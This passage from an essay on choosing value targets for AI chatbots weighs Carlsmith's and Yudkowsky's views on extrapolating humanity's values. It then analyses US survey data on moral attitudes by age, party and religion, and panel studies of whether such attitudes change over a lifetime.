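But Carlsmith doesn't accept that all such influence is tyranny. He argues that creating a person who will love joy is different from breaking into someone's house and altering their brain so that they love it. The person created has lost nothing, and is as free as anyone else to act on their values, whoever or whatever caused them. Leaving values to chance isn't obviously better either, since natural processes have no concern for anybody. He still thinks tyranny over the future is possible, for example if a dictator filled the world with happy, loyal copies of himself. Carlsmith wants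 humanity to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice.

His distinction between creating people and altering them does less to excuse developers than it might seem to, because chatbots influence children who already exist. As Carlsmith says, very young children don't have settled values to consult, so adults can't avoid shaping them. How adults do it matters more. He thinks consent, understanding and the freedom to walk away all make a difference, and so does the method, since offering someone an argument is very different from rewiring their brain. A chatbot that gives a 12-year-old reasons she can discuss with her parents does better by these standards than one that quietly rewards her for agreeing.

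### Someone living has to choose the method

No way of idealising people's values is neutral. One developer might ask what people would think if they had all the relevant facts, and another what they would think after years of living alongside those they disagree with. The two methods could well give different answers on assisted dying, and the people choosing between the methods will have their own views on it.

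Yudkowsky concedes that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision", and that different starting points might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He defends the approach with a test of fairness, in which extremists whose morals you detest are building the AI and honestly want to avoid a terrible mistake. You can't usefully tell them to adopt your values, but you could ask them to consider what they would think if they knew more, and to include everyone else in the process. He argues that you should then follow the same advice.

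The test is useful for disputes about age. A 70-year-old programmer who wanted to give extra weight to the old would have to accept a 25-year-old programmer favouring the young, so neither could recommend the rule "favour people like me". But it doesn't help us choose between two methods of idealisation that both pass it.

### Reflection may not bring agreement

People might also keep disagreeing no matter how long they reflected. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI leave options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, and shut down safely if people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate. That would avoid imposing a false consensus, but it would leave the disagreement unresolved.

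Some devout people, on learning that a better-informed version of themselves would have lost their faith, might keep the faith and distrust the method. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life we should defer to a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees, because we are bad at guessing what others would want and too eager to interfere for their own good. He thinks a vastly more capable AI calls for different precautions. Today's developers are much more like a person second-guessing a friend than like such an AI.

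Even if everyone's idealised values did agree, people might find the result appalling. Yudkowsky imagines showing America in 2000 to Americans in 1800. Many abolitionists would have been glad that slavery was gone but disgusted by interracial marriage. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would approve or veto the outcome before the AI acted, but he doesn't decide whether this is wise. If living people can veto whatever shocks them, the outcome again depends on their present attitudes, but without a veto they have to trust a process they can't check.

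### Answering today's users

A chatbot has to respond to moral questions before humanity has finished reflecting on them. If a woman asks whether it would be wrong to help her dying father end his life, even refusing to discuss it reflects a moral view. Idealised values are unknown, and a promise to review the answer in five years doesn't settle what the chatbot should say now.

Defenders of the third position can reply that today's attitudes may guide today's answers as long as nobody treats them as final. The chatbot could explain the main arguments, tell her that thoughtful people disagree, and avoid pressing her towards either side. This reply is reasonable, but it means the third position isn't enough on its own, because a developer still needs an interim target and so has to decide whether to give every age group equal weight.

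### Changes for the worse

A system that can adopt better values can also adopt worse ones. AI might itself make people's values worse, even if it behaves well. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a model in which some people are selfish and others cooperate only if their partners do. An AI that stops its user from cheating makes the user's promise to cooperate believable, so conditional cooperators cooperate. But selfish people then do better materially, and conditional cooperators become rarer over time. Eventually nobody uses the moral AI. The outcome can be better if people can refuse to deal with one another, though selfish people can still take over. If a developer kept updating its target values to match such a population, those values would become selfish too.

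One safeguard is to make some changes harder than others. A developer could require broad agreement over several reviews before removing a protection against cruelty, but allow small changes of tone after a single review. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that stopping something should take less agreement than starting it. The drawback is that a mistaken protection would also last longer.

The strongest candidates for special protection are the conditions that let people notice and correct mistakes, such as free discussion, access to different views, and the power to change or switch off the system. Protecting them means locking in some of our own values, and the closed communities described earlier would object because they reject openness. Defenders of the third position can answer that later generations could still give up these freedoms if they inherited them, but might be unable to gain them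 if they didn't.

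## How far moral attitudes differ between age groups

On most moral questions, young and old Americans differ less than people on opposite sides in politics or religion do.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from three studies of American adults. *Individuality and Moral Behavior* (Cox and Hammond, 2025) reports a survey of 5,451 people, conducted in July and August 2025 by the Survey Center on American Life, part of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. It mostly compares adults under 30 with those aged 65 and over. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) uses two Pew Research Center surveys from spring 2025, with 3,605 and 8,937 respondents, to compare views of 15 behaviours. Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,001 adults in May 2026 and asked whether various behaviours were morally acceptable or morally wrong. In the other two studies, people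 could also answer that something was not a moral issue.

### Where the gaps are widest

Gallup's widest age gaps are on sexuality, gender and abortion, followed by religion and marriage. All figures in this table are percentages.

| View | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over | Gap, youngest to oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 81 | 64 | 48 | 33 |
| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable | 57 | 40 | 24 | 33 |
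| Abortion is morally acceptable | 68 | 47 | 37 | 31 |
| The law should recognise same-sex marriages | 78 | 70 | 52 | 26 |
| It would be good for society if more Americans were religious | 49 | 66 | 75 | 26 |
| It is very important that couples who plan to stay together marry | 28 | 28 | 50 | 22 |
| Moral values in the country are getting worse | 81 | 82 | 77 | 4 |
| The state of moral values is poor | 55 | 55 | 58 | 3 |
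| The federal government should promote moral values | 43 | 46 | 46 | 3 |

The first two rows have the same gap, but 62% of all adults accepted gay or lesbian relations, while 38% accepted changing one's gender. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) also reports these figures.

Gallup gives a margin of error of ±4 points for the whole sample and ±5 for the questions on moral acceptability, each of which it put to about 750 people. It gives none for age groups. If those 750 people divided evenly into three groups, the margin would be about ±9 points (5 × √3) for each group and ±12 for the gap between two groups. The true gap on changing one's gender could therefore easily be 25 points or 40, but it is very unlikely to be zero. The gaps of three or four points at the bottom of the table could well be due to chance. Most people in every age group told Gallup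 that the country's morals were getting worse, though they may have meant different things.

The age at which opinion changes also matters. Acceptance of changing one's gender falls steadily from the youngest group to the oldest. On marriage, Gallup found no difference between the two younger groups, and only people aged 55 and over differed. A developer that gave extra weight to people under 35 would therefore favour a distinctive view on changing one's gender, but on marriage it would favour a view that people in their forties share.

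### The surveys disagree about the young

Surveys on abortion and homosexuality found similar levels of disapproval among their oldest respondents but different levels among their youngest. Gallup found that 26% of its youngest group and 52% of its oldest called abortion wrong. The figures were 40% and 49% in Evans and Corichi's report, and 44% and 52% in Cox and Hammond's. In both the Gallup and Pew surveys, 46% of the oldest group called homosexuality wrong, compared with 15% of Gallup's youngest group and 30% of Pew's.

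The obvious differences in method don't explain this. Gallup's youngest group goes up to 34 instead of 29, which should make it slightly stricter on both issues. Gallup also didn't offer "not a moral issue" as an answer, which should have pushed some undecided people towards "wrong". Chance may explain part of it, because Gallup's youngest group is small. Young people who answer pollsters' calls may be unusual, or may be less willing to express disapproval to a live interviewer than on a website. The wording may matter too, since Gallup asked about "gay or lesbian relations" and Pew about "homosexuality". I would rely more on the two larger surveys for the size of the gaps, so Gallup's 31-point gap on abortion is probably too high.

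### Where the young are stricter

Evans and Corichi found that adults under 30, whom people often describe as more permissive, were more likely than those aged 65 and over to condemn nine of the 15 behaviours. A few of the differences are tiny. This table gives the percentage of each group who called each behaviour morally wrong. Each party includes people who lean towards it.

| Behaviour | 18–29 | 65 and over | Republicans | Democrats |
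|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being extremely rich | 33 | 10 | 7 | 29 |
| Spanking children | 35 | 18 | 12 | 35 |
| The death penalty | 43 | 29 | 20 | 48 |
| Getting a divorce | 28 | 18 | 33 | 13 |
| Using contraceptives | 13 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Using IVF to get pregnant | 14 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Eating meat | 7 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Gambling | 33 | 29 | 33 | 24 |
| Drinking alcohol | 17 | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Having an extramarital affair | 89 | 91 | 93 | 88 |
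| Using marijuana | 21 | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| Ending one's life with a doctor's help | 33 | 39 | 48 | 23 |
| Having an abortion | 40 | 49 | 71 | 24 |
| Homosexuality | 30 | 46 | 59 | 20 |
| Viewing pornography | 45 | 67 | 65 | 39 |

Cox and Hammond found larger age differences than Pew on drinking and internet gambling. In their survey, 26% of young adults and 15% of seniors thought drinking was wrong, while 45% of young adults and 36% of seniors thought internet gambling was wrong.

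It isn't clear why young people should be stricter about drinking or divorce. Part of the reason may be that younger Americans are more often Hispanic than older ones. In the Pew surveys, Hispanic Catholics were more likely than White Catholics to object to alcohol (26% versus 3%) and gambling (35% versus 15%). Nobody has shown that this accounts for the age gap, but two age groups can differ for reasons that have little to do with age or upbringing.

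Young and old still agree on a great deal. If we rank the 15 behaviours by how many people condemn them, affairs and pornography come first and second in both age groups, while IVF, contraceptives and meat come last. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. Pornography is the only behaviour that a majority condemns in one age group but not in the other. This difference may depend on the survey, because Cox and Hammond found that small majorities of both young men and young women thought watching it was wrong.

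### How much two age groups overlap

Two age groups can overlap a lot even when the gap between them is fairly large. In Evans and Corichi's figures, 30% of the youngest group and 46% of the oldest call homosexuality wrong. If we took 100 people from each group, we could pair 84 of the young people with old people who gave the same answer, with 30 pairs calling it wrong and 54 not. The other 16 pairs would have different answers, so the overlap is 84%. If we guessed from a person's answer which of the two groups they belonged to, we would be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

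A standard measure of the gap between two proportions p₁ and p₂ is Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

A gap between 2% and 12% gives a higher h than one between 45% and 55%, because a ten-point difference is more striking when hardly anyone holds the view. By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The h for the two age groups' views of homosexuality is 0.33. The next table compares this gap with those between other groups in the same survey.

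| Groups | Call homosexuality wrong | Cohen's h | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 43% and 37% | 0.12 | 94% |
| 65 and over, and 18–29 | 46% and 30% | 0.33 | 84% |
| Republicans and Democrats | 59% and 20% | 0.82 | 61% |
| White evangelicals and the religiously unaffiliated | 72% and 13% | 1.29 | 41% |

Gallup's figures for gay or lesbian relations would give an h of 0.71 between age groups and an overlap of 67%. But in that survey too, the gaps between parties are wider than those between age groups. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports gaps between Democrats and Republicans of 46 points on gay or lesbian relations and 55 points each on abortion and changing one's gender.

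### Party and religion divide people more than age

Attitudes to homosexuality are fairly typical in differing less by age than by party or religion. Averaged over all 15 behaviours in the Pew surveys, the gap is 3.5 points between men and women, 10 between the youngest and oldest groups, 18 between Republicans and Democrats, and 25 between White evangelicals and the religiously unaffiliated. This comparison makes the age gap look relatively large, because it leaves out everyone from 30 to 64, whereas the two parties and the people who lean towards them include most adults. Extreme wealth is the main exception, with a gap of 23 points by age and 22 by party.

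Some of the age gap reflects party differences. The 16-point gap on homosexuality falls to 11 points within each party, which suggests that nearly a third of it arises because young people are more often Democrats. The parties remain far apart within each age group. Among adults under 30, 54% of Republicans call homosexuality wrong, compared with 14% of Democrats. Even Democrats aged 65 and over are much less likely than young Republicans to call it wrong, at 25%.

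Objection to extreme wealth is also more common among young Democrats (48%) than young Republicans (14%). On the death penalty, however, the age gap is wider among Republicans (30% of the youngest and 13% of the oldest call it wrong) than among Democrats (53% and 46%). A developer therefore could not correct for party by subtracting the same amount from every age gap.

### Young men and young women

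Men and women in the population as a whole have similar attitudes on most moral questions, but Cox and Hammond found that young men and young women differ on several questions about sex and reproduction. These are the percentages who call each behaviour wrong at least most of the time.

| Behaviour | Young men | Young women | Senior women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 52 | 36 | 51 |
| Sex with someone you don't know well | 57 | 51 | 73 |
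| Being in an open relationship | 57 | 46 | 66 |
| Watching pornography | 53 | 55 | 74 |
| Making explicit images of yourself to sell online | about 67 | 58 | 92 |

Young adults and seniors differ by eight points on abortion, and young women and young men differ by twice that. Young men's views are close to those of senior men and almost identical to those of senior women. Young and senior men also barely differ on casual sex (57% and 56% think it wrong), so the whole age gap on that issue is among women.

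The survey's overall margin of error is ±1.59 points. If young men and young women each make up about a tenth of the sample, each group's margin would be about ±5 points, and the margin on the gap between them would be about ±7. The 16-point gap on abortion and the 11-point gap on open relationships exceed that margin, but the six-point gap on casual sex does not.

### Whether the young have different moral concerns

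Two people can condemn the same behaviour for different reasons, so researchers have also tried to measure more general concerns. In the best-known scheme, moral foundations theory, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues sort moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents to their questionnaire rate, for example, how relevant it is to a moral judgement whether someone suffered, or whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority.

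Evans and Corichi's results only partly fit the idea that young people care more about harm and fairness and old people more about purity. As that idea predicts, the young object more to spanking, executions and great wealth, and the old to pornography and homosexuality. But the young are also stricter on contraception, divorce and alcohol, and objections to these often appeal to purity or tradition.

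The behaviours are also hard to classify by moral foundation. One person may object to pornography because they find it degrading to watch, and another because of how the industry treats performers. The first objection is about purity and the second is about care, but both people would give a pollster the same answer. None of the three surveys measured the foundations directly, so their results can't be used to calculate an effect size for each foundation.

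Cox and Hammond asked about one broad value, individuality. Of young adults, 37% thought it more important for children to learn how they differ from others than how they resemble them, compared with 19% of seniors. Most people in both groups still chose similarity. The difference gives a Cohen's h of 0.41, a little larger than the age gap on homosexuality in the Pew survey, and the two groups' answers overlap by 82%. Cox and Hammond also found that 55% of young women and 34% of senior women favoured speaking your mind when it might make others uncomfortable.

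Religion may divide age groups more deeply, because it affects how people justify many other judgements. When Gallup asked whether it would be good for American society if more people were religious, 49% of the youngest group and 75% of the oldest said yes. Only 32% of the youngest group thought it would be bad, so most were not hostile to religion.

### Differences between countries

All of these figures come from one country. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) compares countries using the answers of 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Each visitor judged three versions of the trolley problem: diverting the trolley onto a side track; diverting it onto a side track that loops back, so that it stops only because it hits the one worker there; and pushing someone off a footbridge.

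In every country, participants were most willing to sacrifice one person in the first case and least willing in the third. An average of 81% across countries chose the sacrifice in the first case, 72% in the second and 51% in the third. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) found similar agreement in a web study of 659 people. Men and women in both Russia and a Western group from the United States, Britain and Canada judged it worse to cause a death as a means than as a side effect.

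Countries differed much more in how many people accepted each sacrifice. According to The Irish Times' *Would you kill one person to save five?*, 61% of Americans in the 42-country study would push the man off the footbridge, compared with 56% of Irish participants and 32% of Chinese participants. The gap between the United States and China (Cohen's h = 0.59) is larger than the age gap on any behaviour in the Pew surveys, though the questions are too different for a direct comparison.

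Awad and colleagues found that people accepted sacrifices more readily in countries where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones (correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.67). Earlier research suggests that people place less trust in those who endorse such sacrifices, so endorsing them may be riskier where friends are hard to replace. If this explanation is right, the pressure not to endorse them would affect young people as well as old.

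The participants chose to visit the website, and the researchers estimate that about a third were young, college-educated men. They are therefore a poor guide to what whole countries think, and some of the differences between countries could come from who took part in each. But the skew is useful for the question about age, because it means many of the people who disagreed across borders were young.

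Other evidence from outside the United States is also mixed. In the 1990 Swiss referendum on nuclear power, voters over 60 were closer to young voters than those in their fifties were. In Wightman and colleagues' European results, AI models' agreement with people's answers differed more between Sweden and Bulgaria than between any two generations. Neither result supports the idea that morality follows a single path from youth to old age.

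### What "the morality of the young" could mean for a chatbot

We can estimate from Gallup's figures how weighting people by their years left would change the results on the issues that divide age groups most, using the same shares of adults and average years left as in the invented example of a chatbot that compares candidates. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations would rise from about 64% to 70%, and acceptance of changing one's gender from about 40% to 46%, so neither would gain or lose a majority. Acceptance of abortion would rise from just under 50% to about 56%, becoming the majority view. But in the Pew survey, where the young and old are closer together on abortion, a small majority have no moral objection to it even without age weighting.

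As an alignment target, "the morality of the young" can mean what young people in a particular country now say about particular issues. A developer could align a chatbot with those views, and on a few questions it would differ noticeably from one that reflected the whole population. If it expressed moral views in proportion to how common they are among young people, it would criticise billionaires and spanking more often and pornography less often.

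Young Americans are not more permissive than older Americans about everything. The death penalty and online gambling are exceptions, so a developer could not rely on a general permissive outlook to predict young people's views on questions nobody has asked them. Young people also disagree with each other, and an average hides this. In Cox and Hammond's survey, 44% of young adults thought abortion wrong, but the figure was 36% among young women and 52% among young men. And AI values based on the attitudes of young Americans would not represent most of the world's young people, who live in Asia and Africa.

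## Whether the differences belong to birth cohorts and last

The surveys of Americans show how far age groups differ now, but not whether today's young people will keep their views as they get older. Treating the young as stand-ins for future adults makes sense only if the differences are mostly cohort effects.

### Why repeating a survey does not settle it

A single survey cannot separate the effects of age from those of birth cohort, and asking the same question again years later helps less than one might expect.

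Suppose, as an invented example, that pollsters ask whether some practice is acceptable. In 2000, 60% of 30-year-olds and 40% of 50-year-olds approve. In 2020, the figures are 80% and 60%. One explanation is that approval depends only on when people were born and rises by one point per birth year. Approval would then be 40% among people born in 1950, 60% among those born in 1970 and 80% among those born in 1990, which fits all four figures.

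But another explanation fits just as well. Perhaps birth year makes no difference, approval falls by one point with every year of age, and approval at every age rises by one point with every calendar year. On this account, people born in 1970 were at 60% in both surveys because ageing lowered their approval by 20 points and the change over calendar years raised it by 20.

The two explanations predict different futures if the period trend stops in 2020.

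| Year of birth | In 2000 | In 2020 | In 2040, if it was a cohort effect | In 2040, if it was an age effect and the period trend has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 60% (aged 30) | 60% (aged 50) | 60% (aged 70) | 40% (aged 70) |
| 1990 | – | 80% (aged 30) | 80% (aged 50) | 60% (aged 50) |

If a developer trained a chatbot on the views of 30-year-olds in 2020, then in the first case it would match the views of those same people in 2040, when they were 50. In the second case, it would differ from them by 20 points.

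This is called the identification problem, and it comes from simple arithmetic. Let A be a person's age, P the year of the survey and C the year of birth. Then C = P − A, so A − P + C is always zero (ignoring birthdays). Suppose that approval changes by a points per year of age, p points per calendar year and c points per birth year:

approval = constant + aA + pP + cC

Adding any number k to a and c and subtracting it from p changes approval by k(A − P + C), which is zero. So if one set of effects fits the data, infinitely many others fit equally well. In the example, the effects (a, p, c) could be (0, 0, 1), (−1, 1, 0) or (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Interviewing more people would not help, because A − P + C is zero for every one of them.

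We can still calculate two sums from the data. The first, a + p, is how much a cohort changes per year as it gets older, and here it is zero. The second, p + c, is how much 30-year-olds now differ from 30-year-olds a year ago, and here it is one. The problem affects only steady trends. If approval jumped by ten points at every age in a single year and stayed there, a period effect would be the only sensible explanation, since neither ageing nor birth year could make every age group jump at once.

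To go further, researchers have to make assumptions. If they assume that ageing does not make people more approving and that later cohorts are not less approving than earlier ones, then in the example the age effect must lie between −1 and 0 and the cohort effect between 0 and 1. Both of the original explanations remain possible. Assuming that age has no effect would give a definite answer, but one only as reliable as the assumption. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most studies of how values develop make nearly the opposite assumption and treat age differences in a single survey as changes that people go through during their lives.

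### What interviewing the same people adds

A panel study interviews the same people several times. It doesn't remove the identification problem, because the participants' age and the calendar year still increase together. A panel of people born in 1970 would show 60% approval in both 2000 and 2020, whichever explanation was right.

A panel shows which people changed their minds. If a cohort's approval stays at 60%, it could be that nobody did, or that a fifth of the cohort switched from approval to disapproval while another fifth switched the other way. If hardly anyone changed, it is hard to believe that ageing and the times were pushing attitudes in opposite directions, because the two effects would have to cancel out in almost every individual. A panel that runs for decades is better evidence still, because the times rarely change at a constant speed, so an exact balance is unlikely to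 last that long.

Panel studies have found that adults' general values change. The Dutch study followed a nationally representative sample for 11 years. People who joined before their fifties shifted towards values concerned with other people, after which their values seemed to stabilise. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* draws on two long German panels. Members of the first, nearly all highly educated, came to value conservation (such as security and tradition) more as they aged. Their concern for others also rose, but less strongly. If ageing caused this, we should expect some of today's young people to become more traditional too. But caring more about tradition in general need not change anyone's judgement of a particular practice, and accepting divorce may itself be traditional after a few decades.

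### Inglehart's theory of formative years

The best-known argument that generational differences last comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. He argued that people give priority to whatever was scarce when they were growing up, and that they mostly keep the priorities they form before adulthood. Western Europeans who grew up with war or economic depression should therefore care most about security for the rest of their lives, while those who grew up in the prosperity after 1945 should take security for granted and care more about freedom and having a say.

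Inglehart tested this by asking people to choose the two most important of four national goals. He classed people as materialists if they chose maintaining order and fighting rising prices, as postmaterialists if they chose giving people more say in government and protecting freedom of speech, and as mixed otherwise. Younger cohorts were more often postmaterialist. In a 1992 article, Inglehart and Paul Abramson argued that eight West European societies were becoming more postmaterialist because younger cohorts were replacing older ones. Inglehart also extended the theory towards moral attitudes. He thought that growing up in security made people more tolerant of divorce, abortion and homosexuality.

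Cohort replacement changes a population's attitudes slowly. If the age structure stays the same, the average adult's birth year rises by one each year, so the average attitude changes by the average difference between one birth year and the next. The age groups that differ by 16 points on homosexuality in the Pew surveys were born about 50 years apart on average. Even if the whole gap were a cohort effect, replacement would lower disapproval by only about three points a decade. Inglehart's theory therefore predicts that a country's values will change long after the prosperity that caused the change.

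The main criticism is that the four goals measure people's reaction to current conditions. When prices are rising fast, more people of every age say fighting inflation is important. The political scientists Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt added that the list has no goal for people worried about unemployment, so when jobs replace prices as the main economic worry, some of these people will choose a postmaterialist goal instead. The index could then show postmaterialism growing during a recession.

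Inglehart accepted that inflation affected the answers, but replied that it moved all cohorts up and down together and left the distance between them much the same. That is a good answer to the claim that the gap is only a reaction to prices. The postwar cohorts also did not become materialists as they grew older, which is some evidence against an ageing effect. But because of the identification problem, ageing could still have made them more materialist while a long-running period effect offset the change. Decades of prosperity could have produced such an effect, because prosperity affects adults as well as children.

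### Sacrificing one to save several

Inglehart's goals are political priorities. *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?* (Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman, 2018) is closer to moral judgement. The researchers asked whether people are becoming more willing to accept sacrificing one person to save several, as in the trolley problem. They had reason to suspect so because people had become less religious in recent decades and studies had found declining empathic concern.

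Hannikainen and colleagues made three comparisons. First, they compared people of different ages, and older people accepted the sacrifice less. Second, they asked members of a panel to judge several of the same dilemmas again after eight years, and overall the members' judgements had not changed. Third, they compared an earlier sample with a more recent one matched for age, and the more recent participants accepted the sacrifice more. They concluded that today's younger cohorts increasingly endorse such sacrifices.

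This is the same pattern as in the invented example. Older people approve less, a given group's approval stays the same over time, and people of a given age approve more than people of that age did before. In the notation above, if the trends are steady, the first comparison measures a − c, the second a + p and the third p + c. The third equals the second minus the first, so it is a useful check that the samples were comparable, but it adds no information about which effect is at work.

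A cohort effect is the simplest explanation of all three results. The alternative is that ageing makes people less willing to sacrifice someone, but a period effect made people of every age more willing, and the two roughly cancelled out over the eight years. That would be a coincidence, though not a far-fetched one, because the decline of religion could have been such a period effect.

Eight years is also a short time for detecting an effect of ageing. If ageing alone explained the gap between 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds, and worked at a constant rate, eight years would produce only a fifth of it. People's answers to these dilemmas are unstable enough to hide a change that small. When participants rate the same dilemmas twice, about a week apart, the two sets of ratings typically correlate at about 0.66, and some people switch sides. Finding no overall change over eight years is therefore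 much weaker evidence against ageing as the explanation than finding none over 30 years would be.

Other research on age does not decide between the two explanations. *The Consequentialist Scale* reviews earlier studies and reports that in most of them older people leaned towards deontological judgements and younger people towards utilitarian ones, though a few found the opposite. Researchers have found this pattern in several cultures with different recent histories, which mildly supports ageing as the explanation. But many countries have also become richer and less religious at the same time, which could have produced similar cohort differences in each.

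Even a real cohort effect might mean less than the word "utilitarian" suggests. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that ordinary people who accept sacrificing one person to save several are applying commonsense moral ideas and do not share the essential features of a utilitarian outlook. If so, a developer could conclude that younger people may judge certain emergencies differently, but would have no reason to expect them to want a chatbot that weighs everyone's welfare impartially when it advises them about their family.

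### Settled dispositions and active updating

Hannikainen and colleagues studied one kind of judgement. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) looked for lasting change in answers to 183 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The questions covered behaviour, such as churchgoing and party membership, and attitudes to issues such as abortion and free speech. Between 2006 and 2014 the survey ran three overlapping panels, interviewing the people in each one three times over four years.

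Kiley and Vaisey compare two models of how a person's answers change. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and each answer is that baseline plus a temporary disturbance:

answer now = personal baseline + disturbance

A woman who normally thinks divorce laws are too lenient might answer differently just after her sister's divorce, but she will later go back to her usual answer. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the last one:

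answer now = previous answer + change

Here the sister's divorce permanently shifts the starting point for any later change. Neither model requires people to reason carefully, or even to notice that they have changed.

The two models make different predictions about the third interview. Suppose a man chooses 2 on a five-point scale in the first interview and 4 in the second. If his disposition is settled, both answers are equally good evidence of his baseline, so the best guess for the third is 3. If he is updating, the first answer is out of date, and the best guess is 4. Kiley and Vaisey combine these predictions in one equation:

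expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

The weighting parameter φ (phi) is the share of the prediction that comes from the second, more recent answer. A value of 0.5 means the two earlier answers are equally informative, as the settled model predicts. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence of updating. The parameter β (beta) measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. It is near 0 for questions that people answer almost at random. For the man in the example, a φ of 0.6 would give a prediction of 3.2 if α were 0 and β were 1.

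Their worked example is whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and the second. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half of these people, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The excess of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, is the only evidence of lasting change. Yet φ for this question is 0.62, higher than for at least three-quarters of the 183 questions.

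For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. Seventy-five questions, about 40%, showed no evidence of updating, including many on abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. On most questions, less than 1% of people seem to have made a lasting change, and no more than 5% did on any question. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that people mostly settle their views on such subjects by about 18, and that public opinion therefore changes mainly as younger cohorts replace older ones.

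The questions with the strongest signs of updating had certain things in common.

- Some were about something that had itself changed. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ of all, and the evidence came almost entirely from the panel in which Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews.
- Some were about habits that other people or physical objects help to maintain, such as going to church, drinking in bars, belonging to a party or owning a gun.
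- All six questions about gay rights showed updating, at a time when party leaders were changing their position and the subject was constantly in the news.

People also updated their views on a few moral questions that fitted none of these descriptions: premarital sex, sex between teenagers and abortion for poor women. None of these was especially prominent at the time.

If people form their views early and then keep them, young adults should update more than older ones. Only 22 of the 108 questions that showed any updating had a fairly consistent difference by age, and on most of those the under-30s updated more. On whether doctors should be allowed to let terminally ill patients die, there was no evidence of updating after 30. But on eight questions older people updated more, including whether suicide is acceptable for someone who has gone bankrupt and whether ageing parents should live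 with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form a clear view on some of these subjects until they have to face them. This gives developers of chatbots that discuss end-of-life care or looking after elderly parents a reason to doubt that a 20-year-old will give the same answer at 60.

### What the test can miss

If everyone in the country moves in the same direction by the same amount, φ doesn't change, because α absorbs the shift. The test detects only lasting changes in people's positions relative to others. A period effect that raised everybody's approval equally would leave φ at 0.5, so a cohort's average can still change when its attitudes are "settled" in the sense used in this research.

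Errors in the answers also push φ towards 0.5, because a mistaken answer looks the same as a temporary change of mind. But a few people who make very large, lasting changes can raise φ even if nobody else changes.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalyzed the same 183 questions with a method that uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. If dispositions are settled, a person who gives two matching answers and one different one is equally likely to give the different answer first, second or third. If people make lasting changes, the different answer is less likely to come second, because someone who changes once and keeps the new answer will respond no-yes-yes or no-no-yes, but not no-yes-no.

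They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 data sets from the 183 questions. The settled model fitted better in 71% of these and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The settled model fitted better in all three panels for 69 questions. The updating model did so for only three, which were about reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to bars, and none of these is a moral attitude. The settled model did especially well on questions about gender (89% of the data sets) and civil liberties (86%).

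The "more than 500 questions" mentioned in the abstract are the same questions put to the same people as before. The second study shows that the earlier result does not depend on one statistical method, but not that it holds for other subjects or decades. Vaisey and Kiley point out that 58 questions favoured different models in different panels, and that neither method reveals how many people are changing.

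### Longer panels find more change

A four-year panel can miss slow change in moral attitudes. If a different 1% of people made a lasting change every two years, the panel would detect almost nothing, but a fifth of the population would have changed after 40 years.

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used 428 measures of attitudes, values and behaviour, some covering as many as 36 years, from six much longer panels in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. One of its models gave each person their own starting point and straight-line trend, so one person could become steadily stricter about something while another became steadily more relaxed. This model fitted best for 297 of the measures, the settled model for 112, and the active updating model for none. The remaining 19 were inconclusive.

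Lersch's findings differ from Kiley and Vaisey's mostly in emphasis. Kiley and Vaisey had also found some updating on a majority of questions, and Lersch also found that lasting changes within people are small compared with the stable differences between them. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) put the average change in Lersch's data at about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. They argue that both sides had been asking whether people change at all, when the useful question is how much.

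To answer it, they divide the variation in people's answers into three parts. V(D) is the share that comes from stable differences between people, V(C) is the share that comes from people's straight-line change during the panel, and the rest is short-term fluctuation and error. Their measure leaves out the last part:

ω = V(C) ÷ [V(C) + V(D)]

If stable differences account for 60% of the variation in answers to a question and lasting change for 6%, ω is 6 ÷ 66, or about 0.09. The median across 609 questions from seven panels was close to that, and the highest value was 0.26. Views on gender roles and civil liberties were among the most stable. Americans with a college degree changed less than those without one on more than 80% of the questions in the General Social Survey, which counts against the idea that educated people are the quickest to revise their opinions.

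A low ω does not prove that people formed their views in childhood, because it covers only the years of the panel. Someone who became much more tolerant at 40 and joined a panel at 50 would count as stable. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's final interview, ω usually fell, so a longer panel would probably find more change in the same people.

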